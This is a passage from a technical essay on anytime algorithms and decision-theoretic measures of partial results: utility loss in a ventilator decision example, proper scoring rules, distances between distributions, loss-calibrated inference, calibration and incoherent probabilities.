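Horvitz added a third algorithm, heapsort, which finishes sooner than the other two. He assigns it a value of 0 until the sort is complete. The choice between heapsort and shellsort at a given deadline then does not depend on the user's weights. If heapsort can finish by the deadline, it is the better choice, because its result scores 1 on every attribute. If it cannot, shellsort is better, because its partial result has some value.

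However, the value of 0 reflects what the program reports when it stops more than what it has worked out by then. In its usual form, heapsort first arranges the records so that the largest is easy to find. It then moves the largest to the end of the file, the next largest to the place before it, and so on. If a user stops it while it is doing this, the records already moved to the high end are in their final places, and a user who values high-end completion could use them.

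Programmers already use partial sorting. Debian's *partial_sort*, the documentation page for a C++ routine, describes how the routine uses heapsort to put only the first few records in order. A call for the first five of twelve records produces 1 2 3 4 5 11 12 10 9 8 7 6.

A program can also report something better than the current state of the file. *Anytime Sorting Algorithms* considers cases where each comparison takes a lot of time or other resources, for example because it requires a data transfer, and where the sort may have to stop early. The user then needs a good estimate of the final order based on the comparisons made so far.

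Suppose an algorithm sorts each half of a file separately and stops before merging them, leaving 2 5 6 8 1 3 4 7. The average displacement is 2.75. If the file was randomly shuffled, the first record of each half probably belongs near the start of the whole file and the last record of each half near the end. Taking records alternately from the two halves gives 2 1 5 3 6 4 8 7, which reduces the average displacement to 1.25 without any further comparisons.

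### Certainty, accuracy and specificity

The sorting attributes don't carry over to most other computations. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, names three more general measures of quality that have proved useful. In practice, he says, different anytime algorithms approach the exact answer in completely different ways, although a single measure for all of them might make them simpler to control.

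*Certainty* is the degree of confidence that the result is correct. One technique he mentions, fingerprinting, can test whether two long files of 0s and 1s are identical without comparing them in full. In one version, the program picks a random set of positions and checks whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even in each file. If the files differ, each check has a one-half chance of exposing the difference. The chance that two different files pass 20 independent checks is less than one in a million. The program gives the same answer, "identical", after one passed check as after 20, but the later answer deserves more confidence.

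*Accuracy* is closeness to the exact answer. The Taylor series for e improves in this way.

*Specificity* is the level of detail in a result. The result is correct from the start, and the algorithm adds detail over time. A diagnostic program might report first that a patient has an infection, then that the infection is bacterial, and finally which bacterium is responsible.

Zilberstein presents these as measures for different types of algorithm, but more than one can apply to the same result, and improving one can make another worse. Suppose that the diagnostic program gives a probability of 0.95 that the infection is bacterial and 0.60 that a particular bacterium is the cause. The specific statement cannot be more probable than the general one, because it is true only if the general one is. The doctor can choose a drug from the general diagnosis if the same drug works against all the likely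 bacteria, but not if each bacterium needs a different drug, however certain that diagnosis is.

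## Utility loss as a distance from the exact answer

Utility loss is the utility of having the exact answer minus the utility of having the partial result. It measures the difference between the two by how much it matters to someone who acts on them. For example, if a doctor would prescribe the same drug either way, having a general diagnosis instead of a specific one causes no utility loss.

When the result is a probability, the simplest assumption is that it is worth as much as the action people choose because of it. Let p be the exact probability that the woman in intensive care is failing, and q the program's estimate when it stops. The staff will take whichever action would be best if q were correct, but her prospects depend on p. The loss is therefore

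L(p, q) = EU(best action for p) − EU(best action for q)

where EU stands for expected utility, and both terms use p as the probability of failure. Using q in the second term would show only how good the staff believe their choice to be.

### The threshold in the respirator case

With the clinician's four utilities, the two actions have these expected utilities:

Ventilate: 0.4p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.3p

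Do not ventilate: 0.05p + 1.0(1 − p) = 1 − 0.95p

Both fall as p rises, because failure is bad whatever the staff do, but the second falls faster. They are equal when 0.65p = 0.30, or p ≈ 0.46. This is the decision threshold, p*, the probability at which the best action changes. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, give the general rule for such cases that the patient should be treated only if the probability of failure is above p*.

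The threshold depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Ventilating a patient who doesn't need it loses 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.30 in utility, and failing to ventilate one who does loses 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35. The threshold p* is the first loss divided by the sum of the two. It would be 0.5 if the mistakes were equally bad, but it is slightly lower because failing to ventilate a patient who needs it is slightly worse.

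Subtracting one expected utility from the other shows that ventilating is better by 0.65p − 0.30, which is the same as 0.65(p − p*). If p and q are on the same side of the threshold, the staff do what they would have done with the exact answer, and the loss is zero. If p and q are on opposite sides,

L(p, q) = 0.65 × |p − p*|

The estimate q affects the loss only through the side it falls on. Some examples:

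| Exact probability | Estimate | Numerical error | What the staff do | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Do not ventilate | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.43 | Ventilate | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Do not ventilate | 0.285 |
| 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.34 | Do not ventilate | 0 |
| 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.04 | Ventilate | 0.014 |

When the exact probability is 0.90, the estimates 0.47 and 0.45 are almost equally wrong, but acting on 0.45 does a great deal of harm, while acting on 0.47 does none. On Horvitz's scale, a loss of 0.285 is as bad as an extra 28.5 percentage points of risk of instant, painless death. The last two rows show that a more accurate estimate can be the worse one to act on. When the exact probability is 0.44, an estimate of 0.48 is much closer than 0.10, but it is on the wrong side of the threshold.

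These are expected losses, so a lucky outcome does not cancel them. If p is 0.30 and an estimate of 0.60 leads the staff to ventilate, the loss is 0.105. The error helps the woman if she turns out to be failing after all, but staff who regularly acted on such estimates would do worse on average.

That holds only if the network's probabilities are right. Suppose the network's exact answer is 0.40, the estimate is 0.50, and 55 percent of patients like her are in fact failing. The formula gives a loss of 0.04, although ventilating is the better choice for them.

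### How far the loss behaves like a distance

For a single problem with a fixed exact answer, the difference in utility between two results is a pseudo-metric. It behaves like a distance, except that two different results are at distance zero if they have the same utility, as 0.47 and 0.90 do here.

L(p, q) behaves less like a distance once the exact answer can vary too, because swapping the exact and approximate answers can change the loss. Acting on 0.45 when the exact answer is 0.90 loses 0.285, because the staff leave untreated a patient who is very probably failing. Acting on 0.90 when the exact answer is 0.45 loses only 0.0075, because the two actions are almost equally good at 0.45.

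Losses also can't be added along a chain of approximations. Suppose one program simplifies the network and gets 0.47 instead of 0.90, which loses nothing. A second program takes 0.47 as its input and shifts it to 0.45. Measured against 0.47, this loses 0.0055. Together, the two steps turn 0.90 into 0.45 and lose 0.285, about fifty times the sum of the separate losses. The numerical errors of the two steps, 0.43 and 0.02, do add up to the total error of 0.45. A long computation built from approximate parts therefore needs an error limit for each part, even if only one final decision matters.

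Statisticians have a similar idea. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* defines the discrepancy between a probability distribution and an act, for a given decision problem, which is zero exactly when the act is best under that distribution. The paper then uses decision problems to define a divergence between two distributions. A divergence need not be the same in both directions, so "divergence" is a better word for L(p, q) than "distance".

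### Whose utilities, and which actions

The size of a loss depends on the preferences of the person it affects. Horvitz measures these preferences with a method from the decision analyst Ronald Howard, in which an analyst asks people how large a risk of instant, painless death they would accept to be rid of a crisis.

Another patient may dread ventilation and give needless ventilation a utility of 0.5 instead of 0.7. Her threshold is then 0.50/0.85, or about 0.59. If the exact probability is 0.70 and the estimate is 0.50, the first patient loses nothing, because both figures are above that patient's threshold. The second patient goes untreated when she should be ventilated, and loses 0.095 in utility.

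A loss of 0.095 may not be equally serious for two different patients. Each patient's scale runs from her own death to her return to life as it was, and we can't tell from the questions whether this span means as much to one person as to another. Converting losses into money only partly solves this problem. Howard measures small risks in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of instant, painless death. In his model, people will pay in proportion to the risk they avoid as long as it is below about one in a thousand. For larger risks, the payment is no longer proportional, and past some point no amount of money would persuade a person to accept the risk. A loss of 0.285 is far outside the range in which a fixed price per micromort applies.

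The threshold can also move while the program is running. In Horvitz's example, the benefit of ventilating a failing patient shrinks with delay. Suppose a delay has reduced the utility of ventilating her from 0.4 to 0.3. The loss from not ventilating her when she needs it is now only 0.25, and the threshold rises to 0.30/0.55, or about 0.55. An estimate of 0.50 in place of an exact 0.90 would have done no harm before the delay. Now it leads the staff to leave her off the machine, which loses 0.195 even though the numerical error is the same.

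The loss also depends on which actions are available to the staff. If the hospital has no free ventilator, only one action is possible, and every estimate has a loss of zero. Suppose instead that a ventilator is free and the staff also have an oxygen mask, which has a utility of 0.3 if the patient is failing and 0.9 if she is not. The mask is then the best choice for probabilities between about 0.29 and 0.67. If the exact probability is 0.90, estimates of 0.47 and 0.45 both lead the staff to choose the mask, and each has a loss of 0.07. Adding the mask as an option increases the loss for the estimate of 0.47 and greatly reduces it for 0.45.

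### Approximations worth more than the exact answer

L(p, q) is never negative, because no action has a higher expected utility at p than the action that is best for p. This assumes that the staff always take the action that the result favours. Suppose that the exact answer comes with an explanation involving all 37 variables of the network, which the staff find so hard to follow that they act on the answer only 80 percent of the time and otherwise leave the patient off the machine. A rougher calculation comes with a short explanation, and they always act on its result.

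If p is 0.62 and both results favour ventilating, the expected utility is 0.514 with the ventilator and 0.411 without it. The rough result is worth 0.514, and the exact one is worth 0.8 × 0.514 + 0.2 × 0.411, or about 0.493. The utility loss is therefore −0.021, which can't be a distance because distances are never negative.

Two of Horvitz's assumptions about attributes imply that the exact answer is worth at least as much as any partial result. The first is that no partial result scores higher than the exact answer on any attribute. The second is that a result becomes more useful when its score on one attribute rises and the others stay the same.

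Clarity, one of his own examples of an attribute, is a plausible exception to the first assumption. A later chapter of his dissertation discusses simplifying the reasoning behind a computer's advice to make the advice more valuable to people.

In his 1987 paper, Horvitz counts a physician's inability to understand a recommendation as an inference-related cost, along with the cost of delay. If the difficulty of the long explanation is counted this way, it doesn't reduce the object-level utility of the exact answer, and the utility loss can't fall below zero. The comprehensive utility stays the same, since this only moves an amount from one term to the other. But this approach fits poorly with the idea that object-level utility is the worth of a result in use, because the staff's failure to act on the long explanation is part of how they use it. When clarity matters, comparing the comprehensive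 utilities of the two results is safer than relying on the loss alone.

### What precision guarantees

Although small errors can be costly and large ones harmless, precision does limit the loss. Suppose someone has estimated the expected utility of every available action, and no estimate is wrong by more than ε. Let U be the true expected utility of an action and Û the estimate. If they choose the action with the highest estimate, then

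U(chosen) ≥ Û(chosen) − ε ≥ Û(best) − ε ≥ U(best) − 2ε

The first and last steps hold because no estimate is wrong by more than ε. The middle step holds because the chosen action has the highest estimate. The loss is therefore at most 2ε, however many actions there are.

In general, the limit on the loss can't be smaller than 2ε, where ε is the largest error in the estimates. If the best action is worth 0.60, another is worth 0.50, and both are estimated at 0.55, then ε is 0.05. Someone who picks the worse action loses 0.10.

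In the respirator case, an error of δ in the probability changes the expected utility of not ventilating by 0.95δ and that of ventilating by 0.3δ. Applying the general result with ε = 0.95δ gives a limit of 1.9δ. The true limit is much lower, because the same error moves both expected utilities in the same direction and most of its effect cancels. If p and q are on opposite sides of the threshold, p* lies between them, so |p − p*| can't be more than |p − q|. Therefore

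L(p, q) ≤ 0.65 × |p − q|

An estimate within 0.02 of the exact answer loses at most 0.013 in utility. If the staff will accept a loss of up to 0.01, an error of 0.015 is always small enough.

Knowing that an estimate was good enough for a decision reveals little about how accurate it was. The utility loss can be zero with an error of up to about 0.54, because an estimate just above 0.46 leads to the right action even when the exact probability is 1.

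The limit also depends on what the result is used for, because the factor 0.65 is the sum of the costs of the two mistakes. If the mistakes cost 3 million and 3.5 million dollars instead of 0.30 and 0.35, an error of 0.02 in the probability could cost as much as 130,000 dollars.

For some decisions no such factor exists. If a lorry is 4.00 metres high and a program calculates the clearance under a bridge as 4.01 metres when the exact figure is 3.99, an error of two centimetres causes the whole loss. The 2ε result still holds, but ε is the error in the expected utility of driving on, which is large.

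A similar calculation works when the program reports a lower and an upper bound, as Protos does. If both bounds are on the same side of p*, the loss is zero wherever the exact answer lies between them. If the bounds are 0.35 and 0.55, leaving the woman off the machine could lose up to 0.0575, and ventilating her could lose up to 0.0725. These are worst cases, and estimating the likely loss also requires a view about where the exact answer will fall between the bounds.

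### The argument for measuring by use

Horvitz's claim that utility loss is the most meaningful distance rests on a view of what results are for, which can be put as two premises. People want results so that they can act on them, and results that lead to the same action are worth the same. If both are true, one result is better than another only if it leads to a better action. A measure of how well a partial result can replace the exact answer should then measure utility.

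Some people ask for a result without intending to act on it. A mathematician may want a constant to twenty decimal places out of curiosity. The woman's family may ask how likely it is that she is failing, and "47 percent" and "90 percent" are very different answers to them, even though the staff would ventilate her in either case.

Horvitz's framework allows for such people, since a partial result's attributes may include its precision, and people may value precision for its own sake. If someone's utility falls by one unit for each unit of error, then the utility loss is the numerical error. But this defence makes the argument much less informative. The mathematician still has to decide whether an error of 0.2 is twice or four times as bad as an error of 0.1, and no decision is at stake that would help her work it out.

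The second premise is true of a decision that people make once and then forget, but it can fail if they use the result again. Suppose the exact probability is 0.90 and the program's estimate is 0.47, so the staff correctly ventilate the woman, losing no utility, and write 0.47 in her record. Then a blood test comes back with a result four times as common in patients who are not failing as in those who are, whatever their other symptoms. By Bayes' rule, this result divides the odds of failure by four. If the staff start from 0.90, the odds fall from 9 to 2.25, a probability of about 0.69, and she should stay on the ventilator. If they start from the recorded 0.47, the probability falls to about 0.18 and they would take her off, which loses 0.15 in utility if the four utilities still apply.

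*The Importance of Being Unsure* makes a similar point about information in general. A message's value depends on the available acts and how someone values their outcomes, so a message that is worthless for one problem may be valuable for another.

A defender of utility loss can reply that the loss should cover every use of the result, including later decisions. This is correct in principle, and it preserves the premise, because 0.47 and 0.90 no longer lead to the same actions overall. But it requires a list of those later decisions. Without that list, one can average the loss over many possible uses, or bound the numerical error instead.

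Even for a single decision, people may not know the utilities or may disagree about them, but a rough range may be enough. To find out whether an estimate has led to the right action, the staff need only the threshold, which depends on the ratio between the reductions in utility from the two mistakes. Suppose everyone agrees that failing to ventilate a patient who needs it lowers utility by 0.35, but opinions about the reduction from needless ventilation range from 0.2 to 0.5. The threshold is then between about 0.36 and 0.59. If the estimate and the exact answer are both above 0.59 or both below 0.36, the utility loss is zero on all of these views.

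If one of the two figures is inside the range, the people involved may disagree about whether there is any loss. They can still agree on the numerical error, and each can multiply it by the sum of the weights they assign to the two mistakes to get an upper limit on the loss as they see it. Reporting the error is therefore useful even to people who care only about the decision.

The loss is also hard to use for guiding a computation, because it can stay constant while the estimate improves. Suppose the exact probability is 0.90 and the program's estimate climbs steadily from 0.10. The loss stays at 0.285 until the estimate reaches 0.46, then drops to zero and remains there. If the exact probability is instead 0.44 and the estimate climbs from 0.10 without overshooting, the loss is zero throughout.

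The flat stretches correctly show that staff who had to act before the estimate reached 0.46 would have done equally badly with 0.10 and with 0.45. But the program is much closer to a useful result at 0.45, and someone deciding whether to let it continue needs to know that. They can't learn it from the loss, only from the estimate's position relative to the threshold and, if the program reports bounds, the gap between them.

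## Measures for approximate probabilities

For a single decision, an estimated probability loses utility only if it and the exact probability fall on opposite sides of the decision's threshold. But one estimate may serve many people. The program's estimate for respiratory failure may guide the staff at the bedside, a relative deciding whether to fly in tonight, and a manager deciding whether to keep a bed free. Whoever stops the program may not know any of their thresholds. One remedy is to average the loss over the thresholds users might have.

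### The loss averaged over thresholds

Suppose every user faces a choice of the form "act if the probability of an event exceeds c". Acting needlessly incurs a loss of c, and failing to act when the event happens incurs a loss of 1 − c. Any choice between two actions fits this form once we divide both losses by their sum. For the ventilator, the losses of 0.30 and 0.35 become 0.46 and 0.54.

As before, p is the exact probability and q is the estimate. With the costs scaled this way, a user whose threshold c lies between p and q loses |p − c|, and everyone else loses nothing.

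Now let the thresholds be spread evenly from 0 to 1. The share of users with a threshold between p and q is |p − q|. Their losses run evenly from 0, for a threshold right at p, up to |p − q|, for one right at q, so they lose |p − q|/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives the average over all users:

average loss = ∫ |p − c| dc, taken between p and q, = (p − q)²/2

Under these assumptions, the utility loss is half the squared error. For the ventilator decision alone, an estimate of 0.10 was better than one of 0.48 when the exact probability was 0.44. But the average loss over all thresholds is 0.0578 for the estimate of 0.10 and only 0.0008 for 0.48. Averaging also removes the jump at 0.46. When the exact probability is 0.90, estimates of 0.47 and 0.45 have average losses of 0.092 and 0.101.

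A small average also limits what any one user can lose, because no user loses more than |p − q|, which is the square root of twice the average. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) gives a more general version of this limit and shows that no fixed multiple of the average limits every user's loss. If p and q are 0.02 apart, a user with a threshold midway between them loses 0.01, which is 50 times the average. If they are 0.01 apart, a user with a midway threshold loses 100 times the average.

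### Scoring rules as averages

Forecasters have also long used squared error to score stated probabilities. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known. For a stated probability q, the Brier score is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. A rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is p expects the smallest penalty from stating p. The Brier score is proper because stating q instead of p raises the expected penalty by (p − q)², twice the average loss above.

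The connection also holds for other scoring rules. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) introduced a method of comparing forecasters that includes all proper scoring rules and all simple decisions between two actions as special cases. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) traces the underlying result to work by Shuford and others in 1966.

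Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, derives it step by step for a woman called Alice, who has a probability for rain and doesn't yet know what she will use it for. For each threshold c, she multiplies how likely she is to face a decision with that threshold by how much she expects to be at stake in it. The product is a weight, m(c), and her expected loss from using q in place of p is

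∫ |p − c| m(c) dc, taken between p and q

Every choice of weights yields a proper scoring rule, and, apart from a few degenerate cases, every proper scoring rule comes from some choice of weights. If the weight is positive almost everywhere, p is the only estimate with no expected loss. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible proof of both directions.

Three common rules correspond to these weights:

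| Scoring rule | Weight m(c) | Weight at c = 0.01 | Weight at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | constant | 2 | 2 |
| Logarithmic | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 101 | 4 |
| Spherical | 1/(2c² − 2c + 1)^1.5 | 1.03 | 2.83 |

The logarithmic rule gives a probability estimate q a penalty of −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. It suits people who expect to make high-stakes decisions about very likely or very unlikely events. The spherical rule suits those who mostly need to know whether something is more likely than not.

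The choice of measure can change which of two programs ranks higher. Suppose the exact probability is 0.05, one program reports 0.001 and another reports 0.15. Halving the squared errors gives average losses of 0.0012 and 0.0050, so the first program looks better. With logarithmic weights the losses are 0.148 and 0.051, so the second looks better. Someone who should take precautions against any risk above 1 percent would do better with the second program, because the first program's report would lead them to take none.

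*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checked the logarithmic case numerically for several ways of combining forecasts. In one test world, a simple average of forecasts scored 0.0891 bits per round worse than the best possible forecast, and the weighted sum of losses over all thresholds was the same.

*Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves that a scoring rule is proper if and only if it arises from some decision problem, so every proper rule measures usefulness for some decision. The proof that every proper rule arises this way is very short, because the decision can simply be which probability to announce, with the scoring rule itself as the penalty. Schervish's result is more informative because it builds the rule from ordinary choices between two actions, so a person can check whether the weights resemble the choices they expect to face.

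### What remains to be chosen

The weights matter only when two estimates lie on opposite sides of the exact answer, as 0.001 and 0.15 do when the exact answer is 0.05. If both lie on the same side, the nearer one is at least as good for every user, because any threshold between it and the exact answer also lies between the farther one and the exact answer. An estimate of 0.10 is therefore at least as good as 0.15 under every proper rule.

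The choice of scoring rule can also matter when someone chooses between two sources of information. In Levinstein's example, Alice gives her favourite team a 50 percent chance of having won. She can learn who is pitching, which will move her probability to 0.75 or 0.25, or she can try a source that has a 20 percent chance of telling her the result and otherwise tells her nothing. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.1875 if she learns who is pitching and 0.2 if she tries the other source, so she should learn who is pitching. Her expected logarithmic penalties are about 0.56 and 0.55, so under that score she should try the other source. A program can face the same choice between a calculation that always helps a little and one that occasionally settles the question.

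The weights people give to differences between probabilities seldom match a standard scoring rule. Levinstein writes that when he is buying insurance, a 1 percent chance of his house burning down is very different from a 0.01 percent chance, which fits the logarithmic rule. But he would act the same way whether the probability was one in a million or one in ten million, and the logarithmic rule still gives significant weight to that difference.

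If several spreads of thresholds are plausible and nobody can say how likely each one is, one can look for a rule that does tolerably well for all of them. Sharma works out such a rule for an example in which the users' thresholds are spread evenly either below 0.5 or above 0.75. The rule's weights on the thresholds must average 2 over the whole range and be at least 1 everywhere. The users' average loss is then at most the rule's measure of the error times a multiplier that depends on the rule. This multiplier is 2 for the Brier score and 4/3 for a rule that averages the two spreads. The smallest possible multiplier, 8/7, comes from weights of 1.75 below 0.5, 3.5 above 0.75 and 1 in between.

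The better guarantee did not produce better predictions in his simulations. When the statistical model had the right form, training it with the logarithmic score gave the lowest worst-case loss. When the model had the wrong form, his rule, the averaged rule and the Brier score did about equally well. The paper is a preprint written with substantial help from ChatGPT and Codex. It mentions no independent checking, though the example's arithmetic is easy to confirm by hand.

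### Distances between whole distributions

A diagnosis usually has more than two possible answers, so the partial result may be a whole probability distribution. Two measures of closeness are standard. The total variation between distributions P and Q is half the sum of the differences in probability:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

It equals the largest amount by which P and Q can disagree about the probability of any event. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

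KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same distribution. It usually differs from KL(Q‖P). For two outcomes, KL(P‖Q) is the average loss with logarithmic weights.

As an illustration, suppose that a complete calculation would give the probabilities P for the cause of an infection, and two quick methods give A and B:

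| | Bacterial | Viral | Fungal | TV from P | KL(P‖·) | KL(·‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.05 | infinite | 0.051 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.071 | 0.089 |

A is closer by total variation and by KL(·‖P), but KL(P‖A) is infinite because A assigns zero probability to something that can happen. Either ranking may suit a doctor, depending on the decision she faces. If she should give an antifungal drug whenever the probability of a fungus exceeds 0.03, she would withhold it if she relied on A but not if she relied on B. If she should give an antibiotic whenever bacteria are more likely than not, she would choose correctly with A and incorrectly with B.

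Total variation limits the loss for every decision, including those with many possible actions, as long as the utilities lie between 0 and 1. Replacing P with Q moves a total probability of TV(P, Q) from some outcomes to others. The most this can do to an action's expected utility is to move all of that probability from outcomes worth 0 to outcomes worth 1, or the reverse. Every expected utility is therefore off by at most TV(P, Q), and by the 2ε bound,

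utility loss ≤ 2 × TV(P, Q)

Acting on A thus loses at most 0.10, and acting on B at most 0.30. No smaller multiple of the total variation bounds the loss for all decisions. If a coin has a 0.55 chance of heads and the estimate is 0.50, the total variation is 0.05. Someone who relies on the estimate and earns 1 for a correct guess will be indifferent between heads and tails, but picking tails loses 0.10 on average, twice the total variation.

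The Kullback–Leibler divergence also limits the utility loss. The logarithmic weight 1/(c(1 − c)) is never below 4, so for two outcomes the divergence is at least 4 × (p − q)²/2, or 2(p − q)². The same bound holds for any number of outcomes, with total variation in place of |p − q|, because merging the outcomes into two groups can't increase the divergence. This is Pinsker's inequality, and it limits the utility loss to √(2 × KL), with the divergence taken in either direction.

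These limits can be far too cautious for a large model. Suppose that each of 37 independent yes-or-no variables has a probability of 0.50 and a program estimates each at 0.55. The total variation is 0.05 for each variable but about 0.24 for all 37 together. If a decision depends on only one variable, the total variation for that variable limits the loss to 0.10, while the total variation for all 37 gives a limit of 0.48.

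### Fitting the approximation to the decision

When the decision to be made is known in advance, the program can take it into account while it computes. *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) describes an operator who must choose between shutting down a nuclear power plant and leaving it running. Running it above a critical temperature causes a meltdown, while shutting it down causes a moderate loss at any temperature. The measurements give a distribution for the temperature with a large hump at safe values and a small one around the critical value. The operator wants to replace this distribution with a single bell curve.

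The bell curve that minimizes KL(Q‖P) fits the large hump and misses the small one. The curve that minimizes KL(P‖Q) matches the overall mean and spread but still understates the probability of overheating. Both lead the operator to keep the plant running when it should be shut down. A third curve fits the distribution badly in some places but leads to the right decision.

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues therefore propose choosing, from the simple distributions available, the one that minimizes

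R_P(a_Q) − R_P(a_P)

Here R_P(a) is the expected loss from action a when P is correct, and a_Q is the action that would be best if Q were correct. This extends the utility loss from single probabilities to distributions. With only two actions, infinitely many curves achieve the minimum, because any curve that leads to the right action achieves it.

The formula contains P, which the program can't compute exactly, so Lacoste-Julien and colleagues use a procedure that alternates between two steps. It fits Q to a version of P that gives extra weight to the conditions in which the current action does well, then picks the best action for the new Q. The procedure needs only relative probabilities under P, which are often easy to calculate. But each fit favours the action already chosen, and the procedure doesn't minimize the formula directly.

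They tested it on 100 artificial data sets, each with 15 labelled points from which a program had to learn to assign new points to one of two classes. One kind of mistake always cost 1, and the cost of the other ranged from 1 down to 0.05. They compared their method with the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the most probable value, and with expectation propagation, which aims at a small KL(P‖Q). Neither of these takes the costs into account. A score of 0 means decisions as good as those from the exact distribution, and 1 means the opposite decision every time. These are the results for new points from the same range as the training points:

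| Decision threshold | Laplace | Loss-calibrated | Expectation propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |
| 0.16 | 0.0099 | 0.0084 | 0.0011 |
| 0.05 | 0.1891 | 0.1890 | 0.0033 |

Taking the losses into account improved on the Laplace approximation slightly in the middle row and hardly at all in the last, where the losses were most unequal. It made the results worse in some tests on points from a different range. Expectation propagation did far better when the losses were unequal, although it did not use them. On these small problems, using a better general approximation helped more than fitting a crude one to the decision.

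Lacoste-Julien and colleagues suggested combining the two ideas, and *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022) developed a method for this. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) extended loss calibration from choices among a few classes to decisions such as predicting a number.

*Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation* (Plummer, 2026) measures how far an approximation is from leading to an acceptable action by the smallest Kullback–Leibler change that would make it do so. Suppose the right choice is to act, but the estimated probability is below the 0.5 threshold for acting. An estimate of 0.10 is 0.511 away from the right decision, while an estimate of 0.45 is only 0.005 away. Both estimates have the same utility loss, so Plummer's measure shows progress that the loss does not. Using the measure still requires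 knowing which action is right.

Plummer also gives an example with four unknown quantities. The first two have a correlation of 0.70, and the last two have a correlation of 0.35. One approximation keeps only the stronger correlation, and the other keeps only the weaker. KL(Q‖P) is 0.074 for the first approximation and 0.624 for the second, so the first is closer to the exact distribution by this measure. But if the task is to estimate the variance of a combination of the last two quantities, the first approximation has a loss of 0.1225 and the second has none.

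*Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) instead computes a general-purpose approximation, draws samples from it, and reweights them towards the exact distribution when evaluating a decision. The same approximation can therefore be used for several decisions.

### Calibration for every user at once

A program that makes many estimates can also be judged by its record. Its estimates are calibrated if the event happens in 40 percent of the cases where it reports 0.40, and likewise for every other probability it reports. Calibration leads to a guarantee that holds for users with any threshold.

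Let r be the share of cases in which the event happens among those where the program reports q. A user who knew r would act whenever r exceeded her threshold. If she takes the report at face value instead, she makes a different choice only when her threshold lies between q and r, and she then loses at most |r − q|. Averaging over all reports gives

loss from taking the reports at face value ≤ average of |r − q|

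The right-hand side is the calibration error. It doesn't depend on the threshold, so it limits the average loss for every user whose two costs add up to 1. Suppose a program reports a probability of 0.40 for each of 100 patients, of whom 50 are failing, and 0.80 for each of another 100, of whom 74 are failing. The calibration error is the average of 0.10 and 0.06, or 0.08. A user with a threshold of 0.45 makes the wrong choice for the first group and loses an average of 0.05 per patient in that group, or 0.025 per patient over all 200.

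*Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) deals with more complicated decisions. It requires a program's estimates of users' losses to be accurate for every loss function and decision rule in chosen classes. This is hard to check when the loss functions are complicated, so the paper approximates them with a simpler class. One of its lemmas shows that estimates accurate to within ε/2 for the simpler class are accurate to within ε for the original one.

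But calibration measures reports against the best use of those same reports, not against the exact answers. Suppose the exact probability is 0.90 for half the patients and 0.30 for the other half, and a program saves time by reporting 0.60 for everyone. If the exact probabilities match the actual frequencies, the reports are perfectly calibrated. Yet the staff will ventilate all the patients, and those whose exact probability is 0.30 each lose 0.105 in utility.

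The average squared error is the average of (r − q)², which comes from miscalibration, plus the average of (p − r)², which comes from giving the same report to patients whose exact probabilities differ. In this example the first part is zero and the second is 0.09.

### Probabilities that contradict one another

An unfinished computation can also produce probabilities that can't all be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) gives the example of someone who believes more strongly that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number. Probabilities are called coherent if they obey the axioms of probability theory. These don't, because six is an even number, so landing on six can't be more probable than landing on an even number. Someone who hasn't had time to work out what their beliefs imply can easily end up with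 incoherent probabilities.

Suppose a program uses separate runs to calculate the probability that the woman is failing and the probability that she is not, and stops both runs early. It reports 0.48 and 0.62, which add up to 1.10. The staff's decision now depends on which probability they check. They will ventilate her if they check whether the probability of failure is above 0.46, but not if they check whether the probability of no failure is above 0.54.

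The probability theorist Bruno de Finetti gave two arguments against incoherent beliefs, one about bets and one about squared error. In *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane describe how both arguments lead to the same concept of coherence, and give conditions under which other strictly proper scoring rules can replace squared error. Each argument also suggests a way to measure how incoherent a set of probabilities is, and the two measures can disagree.

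The betting argument treats a probability as a fair price. Someone who holds the program's probabilities would pay 0.48 for a ticket worth 1 if the woman is failing, and 0.62 for a ticket worth 1 if she is not. Together the tickets cost 1.10 and pay 1 whatever happens, so the buyer always loses 0.10. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. A larger guaranteed loss suggests greater incoherence, but buying ten of each ticket would lose ten times as much, so the measure needs a limit on the size of the bets.

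The accuracy argument depends on finding coherent probabilities with a lower penalty in every possible case. The coherent pair nearest to 0.48 and 0.62 is 0.43 and 0.57. Switching to this pair lowers the total squared error from 0.6548 to 0.6498 if the woman is failing, and from 0.3748 to 0.3698 if she isn't. The reduction in both cases is 0.005, which is the square of the straight-line distance between the two pairs.

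How these measures rank two sets of probabilities depends on how they treat the number of statements. Suppose another program assigns 0.29 to each of four possible causes of an illness, exactly one of which must be present. These add up to 1.16. Compare it with the first program:

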